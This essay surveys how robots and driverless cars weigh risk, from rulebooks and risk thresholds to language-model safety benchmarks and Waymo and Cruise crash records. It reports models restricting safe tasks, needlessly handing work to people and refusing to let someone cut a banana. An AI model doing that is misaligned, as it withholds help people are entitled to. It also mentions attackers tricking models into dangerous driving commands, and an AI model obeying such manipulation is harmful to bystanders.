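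The behavior of the simulated traffic also affects the results. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's simple simulated drivers with more realistic ones and found that planners made of hand-written rules lost their advantage. Those rules are a method of choosing a path and are not necessarily traffic laws, but either kind of rule may fail among people who bargain, hesitate or take advantage, even if it works among predictable simulated drivers. None of these four studies put a planner among real people.

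### Prohibitions under risk

All three devices eventually need a figure for how likely a breach is allowed to be. Philosophers, including Frank Jackson and Michael Smith in 2006, have found the same difficulty in absolute prohibitions. Suppose a hospital forbids its robot from ever injuring a patient. Nearly everything the robot does carries some chance of injuring one, including standing still, since somebody may trip over it. The rule forbids every option if it covers any chance of injury, but permits almost anything if it covers only injuries that are certain to happen. The obvious solution is to forbid only actions whose chance of injury exceeds some threshold, such as one in a thousand.

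The threshold of one in a thousand seems arbitrary. It allows passing someone at a risk of 0.0009 for the most trivial reason, but forbids it at a risk of 0.0011 even if the robot is carrying blood to an operating theatre. Worse, acts that are each below the threshold can exceed it together. If the robot passes two patients with a risk of 0.0008 each, the chance that it injures somebody is about 0.0016, so it may pass either patient but not both. This is a particular problem for robots that replan several times a second, because even a tiny risk at each step soon adds up.

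One reply is that any precise threshold, such as a speed limit or voting age, looks arbitrary when examined closely, but a society is still better off having one. This addresses the objection to the exact number, but not the objection to adding acts together.

A defender of the threshold can apply it to a whole course of action. The robot would have a daily risk allowance and use some of it on each pass, much as Chow and Pavone's planner carries its remaining allowance from step to step. The drawback is that a patient may have to wait in the evening because the robot used up its allowance on other people in the morning.

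In a more attractive version, the robot owes its duty to each patient separately, so the limit applies to the total risk it imposes on any one person. Passing two patients at a risk of 0.0008 each breaks no duty, because neither bears more than one in a thousand, but passing the same patient twice does, because that patient's risk adds up to about 0.0016. This explains why the two cases seem different. However, this version also permits a robot to pass 10,000 different patients and injure about eight, so the hospital would still need a separate limit on the total risk across all patients.

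Others keep the prohibition absolute but narrow it, so that the robot must never injure anyone deliberately or as a means to something else. A duty of reasonable care covers accidental harm. RSS works much like this. The approach still needs a threshold, because somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable. In RSS, the values for braking and response times set that threshold.

Finally, the acceptable risk can rise with the importance of the task, so that the robot may take more risk for the blood than for the laundry. This matches most people's judgement, but it replaces the absolute prohibition with a very high penalty.

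For a robot on a hospital ward, the most defensible rule seems to be a limit on each person's total risk, combined with a limit for the whole hospital. A self-driving car in a city has no record of the risk it has imposed on each pedestrian, so its makers have to rely on limits per trip or per hour.

### Norms that vary and change

A rule that works well in one town may be wrong in the next, so Censi and colleagues suggest a basic rulebook for everywhere, with regional additions. They prove that three kinds of change never reverse a strict preference the rulebook already expresses: ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, and adding a new rule below all the others. nuTonomy's rulebook had about 15 rules at the time. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

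Adding rules at the bottom of the rulebook works for details such as how much room to leave a parked car, but not for local customs that override a general rule. Censi and colleagues mention the "Massachusetts left", the habit of turning left across oncoming traffic the moment the light turns green. A car that gives priority to oncoming vehicles everywhere can't follow this custom, however many lower rules the designer adds. The designer would have to reorder the rulebook, and the guarantee about earlier preferences would no longer hold.

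Norms also depend on roles. An ambulance may pass a red light, and a physiotherapy robot may hold a patient's arm when a delivery robot may not. A rule can include the role as a condition, provided the robot can tell who has which role. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly make priority depend on the type of road, giving pedestrians priority over cars in a residential street but cars priority on a fast road with a pavement beside it.

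A robot could learn such norms from examples. Censi and colleagues think a car could learn how much clearance to leave around obstacles, because driving habits vary from place to place. They would rank what the car learns below the safety rules so that bad data cannot override those rules. Kuipers argues that only learning can produce criteria as complex as the situations robots face, though engineers might copy what one robot has learned to others like it. Language models are another source of norms.

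Examples of human behaviour can teach a robot to break rules, because people break them. The human paths in Hajieghrary and colleagues' test kept the required sideways clearance only 55 per cent of the time. The rule may be too strict, or the drivers may have been careless, but it's impossible to tell which from the recordings. A car that copied the drivers would adopt the habit either way, and driverless cars have already broken traffic rules on public roads without copying people. Scoring a planner against human examples can also penalise it for harmless differences. The planner that Hajieghrary and colleagues tested lost about 10 points on two rules that measured how closely it followed the recorded human path, although it obeyed the safety and traffic rules about as well as the human did.

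### When designers are unsure which morality is right

People also disagree about what matters at all, and a thoughtful designer may be unsure herself. One proposal, which the philosopher William MacAskill has developed, is to treat this like any other uncertainty. Each moral theory *T* gives an action a degree of choiceworthiness, and the designer weights it by her confidence in the theory:

expected choiceworthiness of a = Σ P(T) × CW_T(a)

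Suppose she is 60 per cent confident that only harm and delay matter, and 40 per cent confident that a machine must always give way to someone with a walking frame. On the first view, passing the patient is better than waiting by 3.1, because waiting has a loss of 10 and passing has a loss of 6.9. On the second, passing is worse than waiting by some amount *w*. The robot should pass if 0.6 × 3.1 is greater than 0.4*w*, or if *w* is below 4.65.

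But *w* has to express a breach of duty in units of delay and injury, and neither theory provides a way to make that conversion. If the duty is absolute, *w* is infinite, and the most demanding theory determines every choice. The robot then waits even if the designer gives that theory a confidence of one in a million.

She could avoid comparing theories by having the robot act on the one she finds most likely, in which case it passes. But if she notices that this view comes in two versions, and she gives them 35 and 25 per cent confidence, the duty to give way becomes the most likely single theory and the robot waits, even though nothing about the corridor has changed.

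Another method scores options on the same range under every view, from 0 for the worst available option to 1 for the best. With only passing and waiting to choose from, passing scores 0.6 overall and waiting 0.4, so the robot passes. If the robot could also drive straight at the patient, that option might have a penalty of 100 on the first view and be twice as wrong as passing on the second. Passing and waiting would then score almost the same on the first view, because both are far better than hitting her. Overall, passing would score 0.8 and waiting 0.98, so adding an option that nobody would consider would make the robot wait.

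No method of this kind is generally accepted, and a designer who picks one makes another moral choice on other people's behalf. Censi and colleagues would take the most important choices away from engineers. They want national or global regulations, made after an informed public debate, to set the rules on safety and liability and their order of priority, and to leave the rest to manufacturers. A public decision would give the patient in the corridor a published rule to rely on and somebody to complain to if she thinks it is wrong, though it would not show which theory is correct.

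## Robots guided by learned models and language models

A published rule protects the patient in the corridor only if the robot's software applies it. Many newer robots choose their movements with a neural network that contains no list of rules or table of penalties. How much risk these robots take is largely a by-product of how engineers trained the network.

### How a learned policy chooses

A learned policy takes in what the robot senses and gives each possible action a probability. In imitation learning, engineers record people doing a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and adjust the network to minimise

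−Σ log π(a | o)

Here *o* is what the robot sensed at a recorded moment, *a* is what the person did next, and π(a | o) is the probability the network assigns to that action. The formula favors doing what the person did and has no term for harm. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, designers specify a reward, which can include a penalty for collisions.

Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, apply this approach to many tasks at once. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a safety benchmark, describes them as joining visual perception, language and movement in a single interface. A typical VLA first learns from images and text on the web and then from recordings of robots. Given a camera image and the instruction "take the tray to room 4", it produces the robot's next short stretch of movement.

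Other robots divide the work. A language model picks the next step, and a separate controller carries it out. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, describe an influential method of this kind called SayCan, which gives each action the score

P(suitable next step | instruction) × P(robot can complete it | state)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the language model gives passing the patient a probability of 0.7 and waiting 0.3. If the robot completes a pass 95 per cent of the time and can always wait, passing scores 0.665 (0.7 × 0.95) and waiting scores 0.3, so the robot passes. The score is the same whether the other 5 per cent of passes end in a short delay or a broken hip. The robot would keep choosing to pass until its chance of success fell below about 43 per cent.

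### Where the attitude to risk sits

A robot that learns by imitation gets its attitude to risk partly from the people in its training recordings. Suppose the staff steering the hospital robot waited in 70 per cent of encounters and passed in 30 per cent, for reasons the sensors did not pick up. A policy that copied them perfectly would also pass in 30 per cent of encounters, but not necessarily when the staff would consider it safe.

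The way the software samples from the policy also matters. Engineers can set a "temperature" T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a 5 per cent chance of a collision on each pass, this setting has the following effect:

| Sampling | Passes | Collisions per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable action | 0% | 0 |
| T = 0.5 | 16% | 8 |
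| T = 1 | 30% | 15 |
| T = 2 | 40% | 20 |

An engineer who raised the temperature to make the robot's movements less repetitive would also make it hit more people.

In reinforcement learning, the penalty for a collision is explicit in the reward, but it affects the policy only through collisions that occur in training. An accident with a chance of one in 100,000 per episode has about a 10 per cent chance of occurring in 10,000 episodes. If it never occurs, the policy may be the same whether the penalty is a hundred or a million. Training on CVaR has the same limitation, because the tail of worst outcomes includes only accidents that the simulator produced.

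A safety filter can override a robot's neural network, so the robot's caution depends on both. Nobody can tell how cautious the robot will be by inspecting the network's millions or billions of parameters. Engineers can estimate it by presenting the robot with varying risks and recording when it stops taking them, but the estimate holds only for situations like those they tested.

### Testing language models for common sense

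Learned models are attractive for robots among people because nobody can write down every rule about where to put a soft toy, how to hand over a knife or what not to serve to someone with a nut allergy. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about such things.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this kind of common sense "semantic safety" and introduce the ASIMOV benchmark to test it. One model suggested a dangerous change to an ordinary image of a home or office, such as adding a small child, and another model edited the image. The first model then wrote instructions for a robot in that scene, and people voted on which were undesirable. Other questions came from American hospitals' injury reports. One describes a school custodian who has just mopped a hallway and is about to leave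 without putting up warning signs.

On the injury questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, both now several generations old, matched the human answers about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for guessing. Their answers therefore reflected considerable knowledge of everyday danger. However, because the benchmark deliberately collects dangerous situations, the result does not mean that a robot using these models would make a dangerous mistake in one of every ten decisions.

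Sermanet and colleagues also tested robot constitutions, lists of rules in ordinary language placed at the start of a model's prompt. They generated rules from the dangerous images, merged those that overlapped, and amended them automatically. In each round, a model generated a case in which a rule gave the wrong result, then rewrote the rule to cover it. For example, a ban on injuring people might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended rule allows harm that prevents greater harm.

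To see how much the rules affected the answers, the researchers repeated the test with a prompt that told Gemini 1.5 Pro to reverse its sense of good and bad but still obey its constitution. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched people's.

| Constitution | Normal | Reversed values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
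| Short "good person" rule, amended once | 88.8 | 61.3 | 75.1 |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

Most of the improvement from 58.6 per cent to the best average, 84.3 per cent, comes from the reversed condition, where the model without a constitution had no rules to rely on and also answered a different question. In normal use the long constitution added about four points, slightly less than the short rule did. It also ran to about 300,000 characters, which is a lot of text for a robot to process before it moves.

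A constitution is easier to inspect and change than a network, and hospital staff could edit it, but it does not specify how much risk to accept. One generated constitution includes the rule "avoid actions that could cause harm, distress, or confusion to humans". Read literally, this forbids the robot from passing any patient. The model has to decide how likely harm must be before the rule applies. If the rules are not ranked, it also has to resolve conflicts between them. In a live trial, a model did not allow someone to cut a banana because its rules protected fragile items.

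### Knowledge that includes prejudice

Text from the web also contains stereotypes. Azeem and colleagues gave language models prompts such as "I am a collaborative manufacturing robot", followed by a description of a person, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers. They used GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, so the figures are out of date.

GPT-3.5 assigned a probability above 0.7 to low trust in people described as "mute" or "gypsy". It predicted that an autistic person would want the robot to stay far away. When choosing somebody to cook dinner, it favoured non-disabled people whether or not the disability was relevant to cooking. Mistral 7B gave Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people a probability of at least 0.7 of being a high security risk. Some answers changed with the label alone, as when Mistral was much more likely to predict a dirty room for a "gypsy"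 than for a "Romani" person, although the two words refer to the same group.

A robot among people needs to allow for differences between them, and some autistic people may well want more distance. But these models relied on associations in text, whereas a designer who calibrates predictions for wheelchair users works from measured errors. None of the tests put a model in control of a robot.

In a second experiment, Azeem and colleagues asked models to rate 31 harmful tasks, including blackmail and taking away people's mobility aids, alongside ordinary chores. They counted a model as unsafe if it accepted even one harmful task, just as engineers would ground a new aircraft after one critical failure. All the models they tested were unsafe by this standard.

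### What current models get right

The strongest models now almost never simply carry out a plainly harmful request, although they don't always refuse it. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They argue that earlier benchmarks, including ASIMOV and its 2025 successor, ASIMOV v2, focus too much on whether to accept or refuse a request. A robot often has a third option, such as carrying soup by a longer route.

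The benchmark has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of two to eight images. The model must choose whether to go ahead, go ahead under stated precautions, ask a question, or refuse. In the sequences, it can also fix a failure itself or hand over to a person. It must then identify the danger and propose a workable next action. The table gives results for the sequences, in per cent. Each of the first three columns counts only answers that also passed the previous stage.

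| Model | Right response | Right danger | Workable action | Went ahead with harmful tasks | Safe tasks restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.4 | 67.0 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6 | 65.6 | 57.2 | 1.3 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.0 | 58.1 | 52.8 | 2.5 | 31.6 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 24.3 | 11.1 | 7.8 | 25.3 | 35.1 |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 14.6 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 83.5 | 1.8 |

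When a sequence called for refusal, Opus 5.5 chose some other response 20 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 32 per cent of the time. They rarely went ahead without precautions, but going ahead with precautions could still do harm. The leading models also often restrict safe tasks, and they sometimes identify a danger without finding a way to deal with it. Even when GPT-6 Astra correctly chose to take precautions and named the danger, its proposed action or precautions failed 27 per cent of the time. The last two models in the table, both built for robots, did far worse. They are also much smaller, and a robot that has to react quickly may need a small model.

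Cui and colleagues tried to improve small models by training them on 40,000 examples. For Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the share of fully correct answers on sequences from 13.1 to 27.4 per cent and stopped the model from going ahead with harmful tasks. But it also made the model too cautious. The share of safe tasks it restricted rose from 47 to 72 per cent, and it handed over to a person in 56 per cent of the cases it could have fixed itself, up from 7.

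These scores are somewhat uncertain because another model, GPT-5, graded the explanations and actions, and it agreed with human graders about 93 per cent of the time. Models can also get many answers right without seeing the danger. GPT-5.6 Sol got 50.3 per cent of the single-image tasks fully right, but still got 32.3 per cent right when given only the instruction. Sermanet and colleagues had noticed the same problem in ASIMOV and wrote extra questions that nobody could answer without the picture, such as whether to place a finger under a particular object.

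### Gambles, wording and unknown odds

A planner that uses a language model to estimate the chance that a patient will step across needs calibrated estimates, meaning that events given a 5 per cent chance happen about 5 per cent of the time. If the estimate is 5 per cent when the true chance is 10, the planner scores passing at 6.9 instead of 11.8 and makes the wrong choice. Neither ASIMOV nor EmbodiSafety measures calibration. Sermanet and colleagues calculated a "violation score" from the model's probabilities for "true" and "false", which was 92 per cent for using a knife on a hand, but this score measures confidence that an action breaks a rule, not the chance that somebody gets hurt. For now, a designer has better reason to trust scores calibrated against recorded encounters, as in conformal requests for help, than a percentage in the model's output.

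Even when a model has the correct probabilities, its choices depend on its attitude to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured this attitude by offering models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50 per cent chance of 20. The study varied the sure amount to find each model's certainty equivalent, the amount at which it switches from the gamble to the sure tokens. A risk-neutral model switches at about 10, which the method records as 9.5, and a cautious model switches at a lower amount.

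The answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed when the researchers reworded the question or reordered the options. Claude Opus 5's answers changed by about 0.9 tokens with rewording and by 1.5 when the researchers presented all the choices together instead of one at a time. One sentence in the paper calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but it was the least stable by these measurements.

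A stable attitude to risk is only useful if it suits the task. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.5 whether the tokens were for itself, another AI or a person. Opus 5 was more cautious when they were for a person, switching at 7.98 compared with 9.10 for itself. Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are stable largely because they calculate the expected value and choose the larger number. If so, a robot guided by one would have the same neutrality about risk that Thoma questions, even though no designer chose it. The pattern is not universal, as the paper reports that Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

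The models also became more cautious as the stakes grew. When the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, the share of it that Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up for certainty rose from about 5 to 15 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to giving up about 8 per cent. A test with small stakes therefore does not show how a model will choose when the stakes are large. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), which separates what a model believes about a danger from what it decides to do, gives more encouraging results. It finds that most models keep their position relative to the others across tasks as different as steering a drone and sorting patients by urgency. The two findings are compatible because one model can remain more cautious than another while both change with the stakes.

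Older models were much easier to sway. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave models such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick a choice between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Other versions described the certain option as 400 people dying. Across four such scenarios, GPT-4.1 chose the certain option every time when the wording described gains, but only 38 per cent of the time when it described losses. The gap between the two wordings ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points across the six models, and shrank in most of them when they could first read more about the options.

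All six models answered without a reasoning step. Chandramouli and Gernand cite another 2026 study, by Ge and colleagues, in which such wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models. That matters because a robot approaching a patient may have no time for lengthy reasoning. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also reports that switching between gain and loss wording changed the category of advice in 32.4 per cent of high-stakes cases across seven models. Most changes were to or from an uncertain answer. Putting every probability into a standard form reduced the problem considerably, and a robot's software could do that automatically.

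None of this shows whether models treat known and unknown probabilities differently. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even chances, so they tested neither unknown probabilities nor rare disasters. Two of Chandramouli and Gernand's four scenarios give a range of 10 to 50 per cent, and the other two give an exact chance of one in three. But the first two concern money and wildfires, the other two concern disease and storms, and the middle of the range is 30 per cent, slightly below one in three, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of giving a range. A proper test would keep the story and the average probability the same and change only how much evidence supports the number, as with the two hospitals that had logged twenty and a thousand encounters.

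The closest evidence on how current models handle ambiguity concerns missing facts. In EmbodiSafety sequences that required the model to ask a question before going ahead, GPT-6 Astra chose to ask 92 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 89 per cent. Noticing that an instruction is unclear is useful, but it differs from noticing that a probability rests on very little data.

### Judging a scene and acting in it

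A language model can correctly write that a robot should carry hot soup slowly past a patient, yet the arm holding the bowl may still jerk. According to *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), such failures occur because knowledge from text transfers poorly to physical contact, real movements drift from the plan, and steps that are each safe can be dangerous in combination.

ASIMOV and EmbodiSafety test only written answers, while benchmarks for VLAs test movements. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) collects simulated runs in which the robot completed its task but broke a safety limit. It scores each limit at every moment, and the score is negative when the robot breaks that limit. If the limit on contact force were 50 newtons and the robot pressed with 80, the score would be (50 − 80)/50 = −0.6. In one run, the force rose sharply and fell again within a single control step. A benchmark that recorded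 only whether the robot finished its task would count that run as a success.

ForesightSafety-VLA covers 13 categories of safety in 66 basic scenarios. Weaker models failed in more dangerous ways, so a designer cannot assume that an incompetent robot will stop. Changes to the scene or the camera input reduced safety far more than ordinary rewording of the instruction did. Making a VLA respond consistently to reworded instructions would therefore not solve the larger problem.

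Testing the same model's judgement and movements would show how closely its movements follow its judgement. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tests both physical safety and reasoning about safety, but on different models. It gives the physical tests to eight VLAs and the reasoning tests to two other models, so it cannot show how often a model that recognises a danger goes on to cause it. Cui and colleagues plan to extend their benchmark to simulated and real robots.

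### Adding an explicit check

Since a learned planner cannot guarantee safety, many designers add a separate check that can block its actions. The simplest checks measure distance, speed or force, and engineers can state exactly what they enforce. Han and Zhu's planner collided in almost half its runs without such a check and in none with it. But a distance check applies the same limit to a cup of water and a cup of boiling tea, and it does not respond when a patient asks the robot to stop.

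A second model can supply some of that knowledge. Sermanet and colleagues propose an independent "safety brain" that compares every instruction with a constitution before the robot carries it out. They have not built it, but they tested the central idea on seven driving commands that attackers had tricked a model into producing, such as one to hit a pedestrian. With a suitable constitution or prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught all seven. But the test was so small that even a check catching only two thirds of such commands would have about a 6 per cent chance of catching them all.

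The benefit of checking a planner's proposed steps depends on the planner and the check making different mistakes. Suppose that 2 per cent of the proposed steps are dangerous and the check catches 90 per cent of those. The robot then takes a dangerous step 0.2 per cent of the time. If neither model can recognise the danger in half of the dangerous steps, the figure rises to at least 1 per cent. False alarms also accumulate over a task, so a check that wrongly blocks 5 per cent of safe steps would interrupt about 64 per cent of twenty-step tasks.

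A safety check can miss a danger because it lacks the necessary information. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes a check that takes a single image and a proposed action, and reports whether the action is risky, what kind of risk it is and what makes the scene hazardous. It could warn against putting a metal bowl in a microwave, but one image would not show that the robot had left a stove on in another room. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) therefore has the robot keep a running record of objects and their states, because the danger depends on both the surroundings and what the robot is about to do. Even a perfect memory would not help if the information were false. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tells a robot that a bomb is a cake and asks the robot to deliver it.

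A yes-or-no verdict also hides the attitude to risk, this time in the examples used to teach the check what counts as risky. The verdict does not show how likely the harm is, how bad it would be or how much risk the same patient has already borne that day. The check also covers only the proposed action, so it misses the dangers of waiting unless the software checks stopping in the same way as every other action.

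## How safety is judged, and what public roads have shown

A robot can pass a safety check that seems sound in theory and still hurt people, so a hospital or a city needs evidence of how the robot behaves in use. A single encounter provides very little evidence, because a robot that takes a bad risk when passing a patient usually causes no harm, and one that chooses sensibly may still knock somebody over. Distinguishing good choices from luck takes a long record, and rarer harms require longer records.

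### How many safe miles are enough

Suppose that each encounter, or each mile, has the same small probability F of harm, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* of them without harm is (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than F, the robot needs a harmless run of

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

At 95 per cent confidence, this is almost exactly 3/F. To show a rate of at most one injury per 100,000 encounters, a hospital needs about 300,000 encounters without an injury. A robot with 200 encounters a day would take more than four years to reach that number.

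To show that its death rate is below one per 100 million miles, a fleet of cars must drive about 300 million miles without a death. If one person dies along the way, it must drive about 474 million. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the American rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate itself takes far longer. To know a rate of 1.09 to within 20 per cent, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, and about 96 people would die.

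The formula assumes that the chance of harm stays the same, but companies keep updating their software and moving into new cities. Hardly any version would drive far enough to qualify if companies counted only the miles since the last update, but if they count every mile, a fault introduced by one update may barely change the average.

### What simulation adds

A simulator can make rare events common and then correct the results to account for the change. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in one of every 10,000 encounters. If the simulator makes her step out in half of them, 1,000 simulated encounters contain as many of these events as five million ordinary ones. The simulator then counts each resulting collision as 1/5,000 of a collision.

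*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that fills the road with moving traffic instead of replaying a fixed list of scenarios. In about 6,000 episodes, the planner of the open-source driving software Autoware Universe crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, more than 2,000 times the rate given for an average human driver. The planner received perfect information about its surroundings, so faulty sensors did not cause the crashes. However, the accuracy of the crash rate depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

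Simulated people who do not respond to a planner can make it look worse or better than it is. If a car brakes earlier than the car in the original recording did, a replayed driver behind may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Making a planner look better than it is is the more dangerous error. If a pedestrian in the recording stopped to let a car through, she stops in every replay, however aggressively the new planner drives. A planner that relies on others to give way can therefore get an excellent score even though the test never checks whether they would.

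### What the crash figures show

Most of the evidence from public roads concerns Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, because it publishes how many miles its cars drive. Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares the number of crashes the cars were in, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in those areas.

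| Crashes in which anyone was injured | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

For crashes of all types that caused serious injury or death, the reduction was 95 per cent. The figures imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85 to 99 per cent. For crashes with any injury, the reduction was 82 per cent, with an interval of about 79 to 85 per cent.

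A more independent analysis also favours Waymo. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Because these reports include contacts so minor that a human driver would never report them, the researchers read every description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met or might have met this standard, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 0.32 times theirs, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

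The same data are much weaker evidence about cyclists and deaths. The rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later count, over five times the distance, is better evidence that cyclists are safer. Teoh and colleagues' sample included no deaths, but the human rate they report implies only about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. Waymo acknowledges that even its larger total is too small to judge deaths separately.

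### Safer than whom?

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo adjusts for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police, but this raises its figure by a factor of only about 1.5. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Denser districts tend to have more crashes.

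Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90 per cent below its benchmark but only 47 per cent below the second benchmark. The second comparison understates the difference, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that might never be reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues counted only the crashes they judged reportable and put Waymo's rate at 0.31, which is 76 per cent below the second benchmark. Waymo's rate is lower in all three comparisons, though the size of the reduction varies.

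Another dispute is over which human drivers to compare the cars with. The average for all drivers includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and people in old cars. The age of the car seems to matter little. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study, carried out by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property-damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for all drivers and 86 per cent lower than for drivers of the newest cars. For injury claims, the figures were 92 and 90 per cent. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

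Driverless cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. About half of the cars in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside. A smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven crashes injure somebody, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the difference. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflates fell by about as much as injury crashes, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

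Jang's study covers every operator but compares the mix of crash types, not crash rates. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were struck, while the ratio for human drivers was 1. This could mean that the cars brake abruptly and cause others to hit them. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than they rear-ended human drivers, which is evidence against this explanation, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

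Operators write their own crash descriptions, and the wording can mislead. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. A language model that read only the descriptions recognised this in 7 of them.

### What the crash figures leave out

The published comparisons measure injuries and damage on selected roads, excluding freeways. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers leave them out too. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits somebody else, the crash isn't counted against the robotaxi.

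Obstruction that causes no crash does not count either. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child*, an article on the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that Waymo's cars stalled at dead traffic lights during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. They blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

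The figures also don't measure courtesy, such as whether a car crowds someone who is crossing slowly. Waymo breaks its results down by city, severity and type of crash, but not by the age or disability of the people its cars hit. The total could therefore be low even if wheelchair users or small children face a higher risk.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. According to the recall report that Cruise filed with NHTSA the next month, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Its fallback was to pull over out of traffic, so the car set off again and dragged her about six metres.

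The first error was in the car's estimate of what had happened. The second was in the fallback, which treated pulling over as safe even though that estimate could be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying in the lane does 1 unit of harm and driving off with somebody under the car does 10,000. If pulling over is otherwise harmless, the car should move only if the chance that somebody is under it is below one in ten thousand. That chance can't be put so low when the car has just hit a person and lost track of her.

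Cruise estimated that a similar collision could happen once in every 10 to 100 million miles, so test drives would probably not have revealed the fault. It fixed the fault by making the car stay stationary after such a collision. Cruise stopped driverless operations that October. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. The omission also shows how much crash statistics depend on operators reporting honestly.

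### Passing a stopped school bus

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car that came from a side street in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 and stopped beside a school bus. The car then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the extended stop sign on the other side.

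NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, explains the cause. The cars had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. An update on 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

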